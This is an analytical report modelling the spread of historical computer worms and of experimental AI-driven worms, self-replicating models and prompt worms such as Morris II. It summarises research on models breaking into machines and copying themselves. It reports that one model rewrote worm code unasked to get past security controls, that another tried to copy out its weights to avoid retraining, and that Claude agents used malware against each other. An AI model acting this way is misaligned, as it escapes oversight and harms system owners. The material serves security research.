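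Slammer began to spread on January 25, 2003, five months after the conference. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that it had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable hosts within 10 minutes. (All three authors of the 2002 prediction were on this team.)

Early in the outbreak, an infected host made about 4,000 tries a second, and the team recorded just under 75,000 infected addresses. The formula gives:

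K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion ≈ 0.07 per second

That means a doubling time of about 10 seconds. The team published a figure of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one. Since 75,000 is a minimum, the number of vulnerable hosts was probably higher, and 88,000 would give 8.5 seconds.

The published numbers don't quite agree. Moore and colleagues give K as 7 per minute and equate that with doubling every 8.5 seconds, but the equation gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. The 8.5 seconds is 1/K, the time in which an outbreak grows about 2.7-fold. Their often repeated doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red looks like the same mistake, because 1/K is 37 minutes when K is 1.6 per hour. If they measured K, Slammer doubled about every six seconds, and the formula would need about 125,000 vulnerable hosts to match. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) puts Slammer's victims at between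 75,000 and 100,000, which fits a doubling time of 8.5 seconds better. The formula is within a factor of two either way.

Slammer had about a fifth as many targets as Code Red but spread far faster because it didn't wait for replies. Code Red had to open a connection to a machine before it could attack, so each of its 99 parallel threads sent a request to one address and waited for an answer. Most random addresses have no computer behind them, so most requests went unanswered. An infected machine made 11 tries a second in total, or about one every nine seconds per thread.

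Slammer could attack a machine without first setting up a connection to it. The worm was 376 bytes long and fit, with its addressing information, into a single 404-byte packet. An infected host only had to send that packet and could then send the next one immediately. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the main limit on how fast a host could spread the worm was the capacity of its internet connection. The fastest host observed made 26,000 attempts a second.

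Slammer's own traffic then slowed its spread. After about three minutes, its copies were making a total of 55 million tries a second. That rate stopped rising because many networks had no capacity left and some had shut down under the load. At the early rate of 4,000 tries a second each, about 14,000 hosts could have produced that much traffic, so hosts infected later added little. The equation predicts that without congestion, the worm would have reached 90 percent of its targets in about three minutes. Network operators began to block its packets within an hour, long after it had reached almost every vulnerable host.

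Bradner (2003) wrote in a February column that Slammer showed even the 2002 researchers had been too conservative. Their 15-minute estimate was too conservative, but the equation held up. Their simulated worm made 100 tries a second, while Slammer made 40 times as many and needed neither a list nor cooperation between copies. They had mentioned that a worm might send as fast as its connection allowed, but they focused mostly on cleverer methods.

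The researchers also revised their forecast for flash worms. In *The math behind Flash Worms*, Granneman quotes the summary of a 2004 paper in which they and a colleague admit that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time such a worm would need. Their simulated flash version of Slammer reached 95 percent of a million hosts in 510 milliseconds. No flash worm is known to exist outside a simulation, and Slammer remains the fastest of the major outbreaks.

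### Witty, Mirai and Conficker

A worm that tries addresses quickly enough doesn't need many targets. Before Slammer, people thought that software on fewer than 20,000 machines was fairly safe, because worms trying random addresses would rarely find such a machine. Moore and colleagues argued that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect that many machines in under an hour.

Witty, released 14 months after Slammer, showed that a worm can spread quickly even when few hosts are vulnerable. It attacked firewall software that ran on at most 12,000 vulnerable hosts and infected most of them within 45 minutes. Like Slammer, it fit in a single packet. Shannon and Moore measured an average of 970 packets per second from each infected host at the height of the outbreak. At that rate, each infected host would initially infect about 9.8 others per hour (K), and the number of infected hosts would double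 in a little over four minutes.

From a single host, a worm with that K would need about 70 minutes to reach 90 percent of its targets. Witty was faster because it had 110 infected hosts within ten seconds and 160 within half a minute. Starting from 160 hosts, the equation gives about 40 minutes, close to the time Witty took.

Shannon and Moore concluded that Witty's author had used a prepared list or had already controlled the first machines infected. That would make Witty the first real use of the head start that Staniford and colleagues had described. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes their conclusion. Most of the early victims had addresses belonging to Fort Huachuca, a US Army base in Arizona, and some had addresses that the worm's faulty random number generator could never produce. But the author may have prepared nothing and been lucky. If some of the vulnerable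 products inspected traffic for a whole network, a packet meant for one machine could have infected a sensor at another address.

Mirai, in 2016, was much slower. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that it doubled every 76 minutes in its first hours. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports nearly 65,000 infected devices after 20 hours. The figures roughly agree, since a worm that starts from one host and doubles every 76 minutes would infect about 57,000 in 20 hours.

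Part of the reason is that finding a device didn't mean getting into it. Mirai tried ten logins on each device, drawn at random from a list of 62. If a device accepted only one of the 62 and every login was equally likely to come up, a visit succeeded about one time in six. The formula then needs another factor, p, for the probability that an attack on a vulnerable host works:

K = p·sN / 2^32

Mirai also departed from the S-shaped curve later on. It leveled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, and rose to a peak of about 600,000 after other people had released new variants that attacked in other ways. The worm didn't survive a restart, so it was always losing devices. To allow for that, the model needs a rate μ at which infected hosts drop out:

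da/dt = K·a·(1 − a) − μ·a

In this version, if cleaned hosts can be reinfected, the infected share settles at 1 − μ/K. If μ is larger than K, the worm dies out. The ratio K/μ is the basic reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the number of other hosts that the first infected host infects. An outbreak can take off only if this number is above one.

Counting addresses can overstate the number of hosts a worm has infected. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, although it never had more than about 600,000 devices at once. Home devices often change addresses, so one camera can appear under dozens of them. To avoid this problem, the researchers counted only the hosts that were searching for new targets at the start of each hour.

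To help avoid notice, each host infected with Conficker made only eight attempts a minute to infect others. *Hybrid Epidemics* (2014), which fits a model to data on about 430,000 of the worm's victims, estimates that it took more than 10 million attempts across the wider internet to infect one new host. At eight a minute, that would take a single host more than two years. Conficker succeeded because each host also attacked machines on its own part of the network, which tend to run the same software and so have the same flaw. The random formula badly underestimates how fast such worms spread.

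Staniford and colleagues had also foreseen the slow approach. They described a "contagion" worm that would spread only over connections people were already making, so its traffic would not stand out. They estimated that such a worm could quietly reach 10 million hosts through file-sharing programs. Shai-Hulud spreads somewhat like this, but it can be detected because it publishes infected packages in public.

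### WannaCry

WannaCry attacked random addresses across the internet and other machines on the same local network. Halstead and Righetti put its spread at about 230,000 hosts in around seven hours, after which a researcher triggered its kill switch. They also say the number of infected hosts doubled about every 1.2 hours until then, but they don't show how they got that figure.

The doubling time of 1.2 hours doesn't fit the other two figures. Going from one host to 230,000 takes nearly 18 doublings, or one about every 24 minutes over seven hours. (In a footnote they give the time as eight hours, which would mean one every 27 minutes.) At 1.2 hours per doubling, the worm would have grown less than 60-fold in seven hours, so it would have had to start from about 4,000 hosts. They don't mention any such start.

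The 1.2-hour doubling time might instead describe the end of the seven hours, when growth had slowed. In that case the outbreak was already leveling off along its S-curve, and projecting the same doubling time forward would be a mistake. Halstead and Righetti project it forward anyway in the simplest of their worst-case calculations, in which a WannaCry with no kill switch and no patched targets keeps doubling every 1.2 hours and reaches more than 400 million hosts in 13 more hours. With a 24-minute doubling time, it would get there in a little over four hours. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that the spread would really have followed an S-curve and would probably have slowed after infecting a third to a half of vulnerable systems.

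The formula suggests the worm would have slowed much earlier. If all 400 million systems had been open to random attack, a worm making one try a second would have doubled every seven seconds. A doubling time of 24 minutes implies that s times N, the tries per second multiplied by the number of reachable hosts, was only about 2.1 million. At ten tries a second, that is about 210,000 reachable hosts, or fewer if some of the spread was local. Most vulnerable computers were presumably behind routers or firewalls that blocked random attacks, so the worm could reach them only from an infected computer on the same network. This inference is rough because it assumes a rate of tries, which nobody has reported for the real outbreak.

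Some evidence suggests that many more computers were vulnerable. Kryptos Logic, the security company that ran the kill-switch address, claimed that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and that tens of millions of computers could have caught the worm. But its count includes repeat infections of the same machines, so we can't tell from it how many separate computers the worm could have reached.

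Laboratory work on WannaCry doesn't settle how fast it spread on the internet either. Halstead and Righetti cite *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that it grew exponentially. Chernikova and colleagues studied 15 recorded attacks on virtual machines, and they modeled spread inside a local network because they couldn't observe the worm moving between networks. In another experiment, on a network of 50 hosts, WannaCry didn't spread exponentially. Halstead and Righetti give that result little weight because the network was so small, which seems fair.

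Chernikova and colleagues found that infected hosts attack in bursts. The pauses between one host's attacks varied far more than they would if it attacked at a constant average rate. The researchers therefore added a dormant state to the model, in which an infected host stops attacking for a while and later resumes. This version fitted the recordings better than the simpler ones. In their equations, a host recovers only while it is active, so dormancy slows an outbreak but doesn't change how many others each host eventually infects.

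| Worm | Early doubling time | Basis | Observed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | Published estimate; the formula gives 10 | More than 90 percent of vulnerable hosts in 10 minutes |
| Witty | About 4 minutes | Formula, at its peak sending rate | Most of 12,000 hosts in 45 minutes |
| Code Red | 23 to 26 minutes | Model fitted to its traffic | 359,000 hosts in under 14 hours |
| WannaCry | About 24 minutes | Average needed from a single host | 230,000 hosts in about 7 hours |
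| Mirai | 76 minutes | Measured | Nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours |

### Speed with many weak exploits

The same calculation applies to the worm that combines ten weak exploits, which would have 10 million possible targets, about 28 times as many as Code Red had. Even if trying all ten exploits slowed each copy to one address a second, K would be about 8 per hour, and the worm would double in size every five minutes. If only one target in a hundred were open to attack from the internet, the doubling time would be more than eight hours, and defenders would have days to respond. The number of reachable machines therefore matters more than the strength of any one exploit.

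An adaptive AI worm would spend much longer on each host than earlier worms did, because a model has to work out the attack, but an ordinary fast program could search for targets. If each copy took over one new host every two hours, the worm would double about every 80 minutes, close to Mirai's pace. It could keep up that pace only while it found new hosts able to run the model, or if its copies could share the ones it already had.

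## What experiments show about worms driven by AI models

The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built spread much more slowly than Mirai, taking about five days to reach half of a network of 33 machines. But it spread among machines that had little in common, whereas Slammer could infect only computers that ran one Microsoft database program.

### The Toronto worm

The worm consists of an open-weight language model released in 2025 and a harness, an ordinary program that gives the model its tools, stores its notes and selects the information it receives before each step. The harness leads the model through a fixed series of tasks: find the machines on the network, examine one, get in, gain administrator control, then install and start a new copy. The model drafts a plan and checks it against a record of failed attempts. When an attack stalls, the harness makes the model try another idea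 or another machine.

The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large models. Earlier tests had led researchers to dismiss such models as too weak to pose much of a threat. Guan and colleagues think small models can plan well enough but mostly lack knowledge of particular attacks, so their harness supplies reference notes and a database of published flaws.

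When the worm captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model there. On a camera or an ordinary server it installs only the harness, which sends queries to the model on an infected GPU machine. A captured camera gives the worm another place to attack from but does none of the thinking, although Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* quotes a description in which the camera becomes "a thinking node in the attack network".

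Guan and colleagues set up 33 virtual machines on an isolated network to represent a company's servers, workstations and small devices. The machines ran versions of Linux and Windows from 2008 to 2024, and each had at least one planted weakness. Some weaknesses were published flaws with patches, including the one EternalBlue exploits, and others were weak passwords and careless settings.

Guan and colleagues ran the worm fifteen times, for seven days each, with no person involved. On average it found 31.3 of the planted weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The copies made further copies for an average of five generations and a maximum of seven. The researchers report that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but that is the percentage of the 31.3 machines whose weakness it had identified. It exploited 70 percent of all 33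 machines.

Most individual attacks failed. The worm identified the right weakness in 82 percent of attempts and got administrator control in 44 percent. It then started a copy on 88 percent of the machines it controlled, so about 39 percent of attempts produced a new copy. The worm made up for the failures because other copies later attacked the same machines again. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the model had picked a suitable attack but written faulty code for it. A model that writes better code would avoid many of those errors, and the best models of late 2026 are far better at writing exploits than a small model from 2025.

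The worm succeeded about as often against weak settings (55 percent, averaged by machine) as against published flaws (52 percent). Its success against weak settings is the best evidence that the model added something. An ordinary program can also carry a large library of exploits and try them one after another, as Guan and colleagues concede. But a badly configured web application has no ready-made exploit, so the attacker has to examine the particular machine and work out what is wrong with it. Patches wouldn't have fixed those settings either.

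The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. For two of the flaws, the harness supplied a document with published instructions for exploiting them. Guan and colleagues conclude that such a worm could start exploiting new flaws within hours of their publication. Their experiment supports the claim that a small model can follow the instructions, which is most of what such a worm would need, but it does not establish how quickly a worm at large could obtain them.

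On a few occasions, the model rewrote the worm's code to get past a machine's security controls, although nobody had told the worm to improve itself. Guan and colleagues therefore stopped treating the worm's logs as proof and checked each machine independently. They also kept the network isolated with controls outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them.

### What the test made easy

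Every machine on the network had a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and every machine could reach every other. The network had no antivirus software, and nobody was monitoring it or disconnecting infected computers. Guan and colleagues disclose these conditions and describe the network as a worst case.

The abundance of weak machines probably inflated the worm's results more than anything else in the experiment. A copy of Slammer lost only a fraction of a millisecond when it sent its packet to an invulnerable computer. An adaptive worm can spend hours on a machine before giving up, so in a company where one computer in ten had a usable weakness, its copies would spend most of their time on failed attacks. A quick scan could rule out some invulnerable machines, but it wouldn't help much with careless settings that only show up on closer inspection.

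The main runs also skipped a difficult step, installing the model on captured GPU hosts. The team had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several experiments at once, so a shared pool of GPUs ran the model for all the copies. When the worm captured one of the five machines that represented GPU hosts, it only started more copies of itself. Guan and colleagues tested installation separately on real GPUs, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. They say the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines infected but may have made the worm look faster than it would be. The worm may therefore need more than five days to reach half the network.

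Guan and colleagues also made the worm weaker than it might have been. It didn't hide, and they left out any feature whose main purpose was to make it harder to find or remove. They withheld the model's name and much of the harness from the published paper, which is sensible for a worm but means outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment. The university is setting up a process for approved researchers to request access.

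Outside reaction has been mostly alarmed. Lie told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call". Lie is thanked in the paper for comments, so the opinion is informed but not fully independent.

### Models that copy themselves

Other researchers have focused on the step that the Toronto team tested separately, in which a model sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could do this without human help. One model, with 32 billion parameters, succeeded 70 percent of the time. But the systems already had access to the computer they copied themselves to, so the experiment tested installing software, which is a large part of what a worm does, but not breaking in.

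RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published the same year, measures whether a model can get money and computers, copy out its own files, install them elsewhere, and stay there. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups, and none of them requires a model to do all of this in one run. Given ten tries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the groups. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

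*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, combined the break-in and the copying. Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, gave each model the name of one server with one easily exploited weakness. The model had to break in, find login details, copy a model's files across and get the copy to answer questions. Claude and GPT models can't access their own files, so they copied an open-weight model instead.

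Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent with the same harness. GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in 33 percent of runs. So did Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, the rate falls to 15 percent for GPT-5.4 and about 73 percent for Opus 4.6.

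Guan and colleagues argue that the harness matters more than the model, and that tests with simple harnesses have underrated small models. The second claim seems right, but the first is harder to reconcile with Palisade's results. With the same harness, the success rate of Claude models rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months. Palisade also tested two Qwen models of the same size, one generation apart. The older one succeeded in none of 25 runs and the newer one in 4 of 31.

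The hardest step also differed between the two experiments. In Palisade's, Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the server in 28 of 48 runs and moved the files across in 27, but it got the copy working in only 16. In Toronto, most failures came during the break-in, and nearly nine in ten of the machines the worm controlled went on to run a copy. The setups probably explain the difference. Palisade's servers were easy to enter and its models had to arrange the installation themselves, while Guan and colleagues had built special tools for installing the worm after the model kept making mistakes.

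Palisade then tested whether the copies could keep spreading. It started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, and in 2 hours and 41 minutes the model had spread to the United States, Finland and India through three different weaknesses, with each copy starting the next. This was only one successful chain. In a larger series of runs with the bigger Qwen3.5 model, the success rate was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. With only one attempt at each step, about one run in a thousand would complete all three.

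Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results would look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's own list of limitations largely supports this. The servers had no defensive layers and stored login details where real applications rarely do. The models also didn't have to find the servers, and Palisade thinks finding reachable servers with GPUs that are easy to break into is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

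All of these experiments measured whether a model can copy itself when someone tells it to. There is less evidence on whether a model would do so unasked, and that evidence is stranger. Palisade cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own files in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents that said Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. The UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although success on its replication tasks rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

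In August 2026 Anthropic found that ordinary programming work can also lead AI agents to use self-replicating malware. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. These goals were incompatible, and the agents ended up using the malware against each other, though nothing in the task called for it. Anthropic had designed the test to mirror conflicts it had already seen between agents in ordinary use.

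### Small models on household devices

A worm that needs a GPU can run on far fewer devices than Mirai could. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, conclude that small models may be months away from being able to spread without one, among cheap devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes.

In one of several separate experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 kinds of hardware. In another, Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, ran split across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, a rate at which a page of text takes about half an hour.

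The experiment closest to a worm used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole cycle. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

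Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate. Some of the improvement may take little effort. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

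Objections came within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The devices had an open port that required no login, the researchers' software started the AI programs, and the instructions told the models to spread. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists two more people with similar complaints, and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

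Kurtzer is right about the facts, and Zhou and Freeman had disclosed the main ones themselves. They call the result an upper bound and say that a full rogue replicator doesn't exist yet. I think the open port is the lesser problem, because Mirai got into some 600,000 devices ten years ago with a short list of factory passwords. The more serious gap is that the model directing the spread ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it. Shutting down that server would have stopped the worm, whereas Zhou and Freeman say a replicator of this kind would be dangerous because it has no central point to shut down.

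Models small enough to fit on one cheap device still have modest abilities. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a 1-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and let it control three devices. It followed its rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. One evening with one model is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's tests, where small models did single steps well and longer sequences badly.

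Bonifacic (2026) argues in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the threat is less novel than it seems. That is mostly fair for household devices, since Mirai, a worm with no AI, already spread through them. A worm that could work out how to infect an unfamiliar device by itself would be new, since Mirai's developers had to write new variants to do that.

| Experiment | How the model got in | What it copied | Result |
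|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2025 | It already had access | Itself | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | One easy weakness on a named server | An open-weight model and its harness | 0 to 33 percent for open-weight models, 81 percent for Opus 4.6 |
| Guan and colleagues | Planted weaknesses on 33 varied machines | The harness; the model in a separate test | 20.4 machines in a week |
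| Zhou and Freeman | An open port with no login | A working model, directed from another server | 8 of 8 devices in four of five trials |

### Speed against reach

The Toronto worm went from one host to 20.4 in seven days, which is a little over four doublings, or one about every 1.6 days. Over just the five days in which it reached half the network, it doubled every 1.2 days. The 1.6-day doubling time is about 16,000 times as long as Slammer's, 90 times as long as Code Red's and 30 times as long as Mirai's.

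These figures are averages, and the growth wasn't exponential. The number of infected machines rose in roughly a straight line, then flattened once only the machines that were hard to infect remained. A network of 33 machines allows only five doublings, so the experiment can't show how the worm would grow among thousands. If it kept doubling every 1.6 days, it would need about four weeks to reach the 230,000 hosts that WannaCry infected in an afternoon.

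Most of the delay comes from running the model. Each target required hundreds of requests to the model to examine the machine, form a plan, write the attack and correct it, whereas Slammer sent each target a single packet. The main Toronto runs didn't copy model files, so file size can't explain why they were slow.

Outside Palisade's test setup, file size would add to the delay. The largest model in the tests is about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer's packet. Transferring it takes at least 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, and 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Palisade's copies, made between machines in data centers, each took 30 to 60 minutes in total.

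In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins argues that moving so much data around a monitored network would attract attention. It probably would in an ordinary office, but the argument is weaker for organizations whose business is running AI models, because their staff routinely move files that large. Those organizations also have the GPUs. Watkins is more convincing about the largest models. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, which would take up more than 10 terabytes at two bytes each, and few hacked machines could run a model that size.

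The scarcity of GPUs may matter most in the long run, because a worm's captured cameras and laptops add places to attack from but no capacity to think. Suppose that each infected machine able to run the model supports r takeovers a day, and that a share g of the captured machines can run it too. The number of such machines, G, then grows as

dG/dt = r·g·G

so it doubles every 0.69 / (r·g) days. The Toronto worm as a whole took over about three machines a day, and 5 of its 33 targets stood for GPU machines. With r = 3 and g = 5/33, the doubling time is 1.5 days. If only one machine in a hundred had a suitable GPU, it would be 23 days. Three takeovers a day for each GPU machine is a guess, since a shared pool did the thinking in the experiment, but the dependence on g holds whatever r is.

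Household devices would avoid the GPU shortage but run the model much more slowly. Fifteen TV boxes that together produce 0.39 tokens a second would produce about 34,000 tokens a day. If an attack took 300 model requests with 500 tokens of output each, it would take four and a half days, and the group would have to capture 15 more boxes before it could run a second copy of the same model. Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days. That seems possible only with a smaller model, or if capturing later boxes took much less model output than capturing the first.

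In return for its slowness, an adaptive worm gets a wider choice of targets.

| Worm | Doubling time | What it could get into |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | Machines with one flaw in Microsoft's database software |
| Code Red | 23 to 26 minutes | Machines with one flaw in Microsoft's web server |
| Mirai | 76 minutes | Devices that accepted one of 62 logins |
| Palisade's chain | About 2 hours, if easy targets never ran out | GPU servers with simple web flaws |
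| The Toronto worm | 1.2 to 1.6 days on average | Linux, Windows and small devices with many kinds of weakness |
| Zhou and Freeman's possible replicator | Days, by their estimate | Cheap household devices, including unfamiliar ones |

The figure for Palisade's chain assumes that each attempt takes 54 minutes, the average in the successful run, and that one in three succeeds. It is close to Mirai's pace, so an AI worm needn't take days if its targets are easy. But servers with both GPUs and simple flaws are rare, so the worm would run out of targets much sooner than Mirai ran out of cameras.

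Guan and colleagues think the extra reach changes the economics of attacks. Skilled attackers can tailor an attack to one victim, but their time is expensive, so they pick valuable targets. Conventional worms attack everybody at almost no cost per victim, but only with the exploits built into them. An adaptive worm tailors its attacks and runs its AI model on its victims' GPUs, so the victims pay for the electricity. A small company with an obscure mix of old software, which was never worth a criminal's time, might therefore become worth attacking.

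Some of these limits are easing quickly. In Palisade's tests, success rates rose within months for models of the same size, and models of up to about 40 billion parameters already fit on the best consumer graphics cards. Storing parameters at lower precision also makes models smaller. At half a byte per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which a fast connection can move in under two minutes. Faster chips will shorten the thinking time, and a model that writes correct code at the first attempt needs fewer requests.

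The Toronto worm's copies already shared the passwords they found. If they also shared attacks that had worked, the worm would need hours to work out an attack only for the first machine of each kind. The tradeoff between speed and reach in the experiments therefore comes from the present designs, and I wouldn't count on it lasting.

For now, the worms' slow spread helps defenders, if they notice the intrusion. Palisade cites a median of ten days for a company to detect one. In that time, a worm that started on one machine and doubled every 1.6 days would reach about 75 machines, while one that doubled every two hours would run out of targets.

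### Prompt worms

A prompt worm doesn't have to spend time thinking or copy gigabytes of model, because it uses the models of the agents it spreads through. Morris II, demonstrated in 2024, targeted AI email assistants that search old messages to help write new ones. A message containing the worm's text would stay in the mailbox until the assistant retrieved it and copied the text into a reply to someone else, whose assistant could do the same.

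Later prompt worms have targeted agents with wider powers than email assistants. In experiments in 2026, AgentWorm succeeded in about 63 percent of attempts across five models. In May 2026, other researchers demonstrated a prompt worm that could spread from one agent platform to another.

Among older worms, email worms most closely resemble prompt worms, since both spread through contacts and rely on the recipient's actions. Melissa mailed itself to 50 people at a time, so it could grow if just over 2 percent of them opened the attachment. If a prompt worm spread between agents with AgentWorm's 63 percent success rate, it could grow with only two contacts per agent. Agents may also read each message as soon as it arrives, without the delay that slowed email worms.

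Two things make it harder for the prompt worm to spread. At a success rate of 63 percent per step, the text would survive a given chain of five agents about one time in ten, even if the models never garbled it. Many people's agents also don't communicate with other people's agents yet, so a worm may have no other agent to infect. That will change if agents take over more correspondence.

Filters ended the spread of email worms, and they could also stop worms that spread between AI agents. If a filter caught 90 percent of infected messages, about what Microsoft's early spam filter achieved with junk mail, each agent would need 16 contacts for the worm to keep growing. At the 99.9 percent Google claims for its current filter, each agent would need about 1,600. But a spam filter can look for a known file or sender, while an instruction to an agent can take many forms and may look like an ordinary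 request. I don't know of evidence that filters for such instructions catch anywhere near 99.9 percent when an attacker is trying to evade them.

There is an intermediate kind of worm between the prompt worm and the worm that carries a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that agents built on OpenClaw, a popular framework for running AI agents, are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could copy itself by copying those files and leaving the model on an AI company's servers. The files are about a million times smaller than a 27-billion-parameter model. The copy needs no GPU, but it does need an account with the company, which the company can close. The Toronto worm needs no account but has to find GPUs.

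## Who released worms, and how often they lost control of them

In the experiments with AI-driven worms, researchers told a model to spread and usually kept it on a closed network. Such a worm would get onto the internet only if somebody chose to release it or failed to contain it, and both have happened with ordinary worms.

### The authors and their aims

Halstead and Righetti sorted the 17 worms on Johansmeyer's list by the kind of attacker behind each one.

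| Who released it | Worms |
|---|---|
| A lone hacker | Melissa (1999), ILOVEYOU (2000), Sasser (2004) |
| Probably a lone hacker | Klez and SirCam (2001), SoBig and Slammer (2003), MyDoom (2004) |
| A group of hackers | Yaha (2003), Storm Worm (2007), Conficker (2008) |
| A state | WannaCry (North Korea, 2017), NotPetya (Russia, 2017) |
| Unknown | Code Red and Nimda (2001), Swen and Mimail (2003) |

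The kind of attacker is reasonably clear for only eight of the 17. Even "probably" is too strong in some cases, since Halstead and Righetti's own appendix lists the author of Klez as unknown. Code Red defaced websites with the words "Hacked by Chinese!", and some evidence suggests it was launched from a Chinese university, but nobody has identified the person responsible.

Four worms (Mimail, Storm Worm, Conficker and WannaCry) were clearly released to make money, and two more may have been. Two worms came out of conflicts between countries. A group called the Indian Snakes released Yaha to retaliate against Pakistani hackers who had defaced Indian websites, and Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine. The people who wrote ILOVEYOU and Sasser seem to have wanted to show off. Halstead and Righetti list broad destruction as an aim of four worms, but put a question mark beside each one.

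The aim of another five worms is unknown. Halstead and Righetti argue that the worms' authors probably wanted either destruction or a reputation, because they had no obvious way to make money from these worms. That inference is weak, because Swen switched off antivirus programs and firewalls, and Nimda gave attackers high privileges on infected machines, and somebody could have made money from either.

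The list is also a poor sample of worms because its damage threshold excludes Witty, Mirai and every worm that failed. Halstead and Righetti still think it shows a real trend, because they see no reason why exaggeration would have changed over time and separate infection counts confirm that many of the early worms were large. Lone hackers released at least three, and perhaps eight, of the worms on the list up to 2004, but none of the four after that.

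### Who would release one now

For each class of attacker, Halstead and Righetti estimated how likely it is that at least one member would launch a data-damaging worm within a year, if able to. They also asked four security experts and 13 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) the same question.

| Class of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
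|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists working alone | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professionals working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State teams of about 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State teams of about 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The near certainty that at least one hobbyist would try comes mostly from the number of hobbyists. If there are a million of them, a 99 percent chance that at least one would try requires only about one chance in 200,000 per person. History also supports the estimate, since Halstead and Righetti count between four and nine destructively motivated worms by lone hackers from 1998 to 2005. They now think they should have modeled the size of each class separately, because a larger class looks more willing even if its members are individually no more willing.

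The widest disagreement is over teams of hackers. Halstead and Righetti base their 4 percent on the record of criminal groups. Some of these groups could very likely have launched a destructive worm between 1998 and 2008, but none released one that it expected to cause destruction on the scale of a country. No terrorist group is known to have released a major worm either. The case for a higher number is also reasonable, because ransomware gangs already encrypt other people's files for money, and a worm would bring them more victims. Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in their own number, and four experts are too few to correct it.

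For the most capable states, Halstead and Righetti start from one attack, NotPetya, in 26 years, or about 4 percent a year. They check this against the risk of war. Forecasting platforms put the yearly chance of war between two such states at 0.4 to 4 percent, and they assume a 20 to 50 percent chance that one of the two would then use a worm, which gives 0.1 to 2 percent a year. But Russia released NotPetya during its conflict with Ukraine, which presumably isn't one of the top cyber powers, so the check leaves out the kind of war that produced the only example. On the other hand, Russia has not released a comparable worm since, even after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

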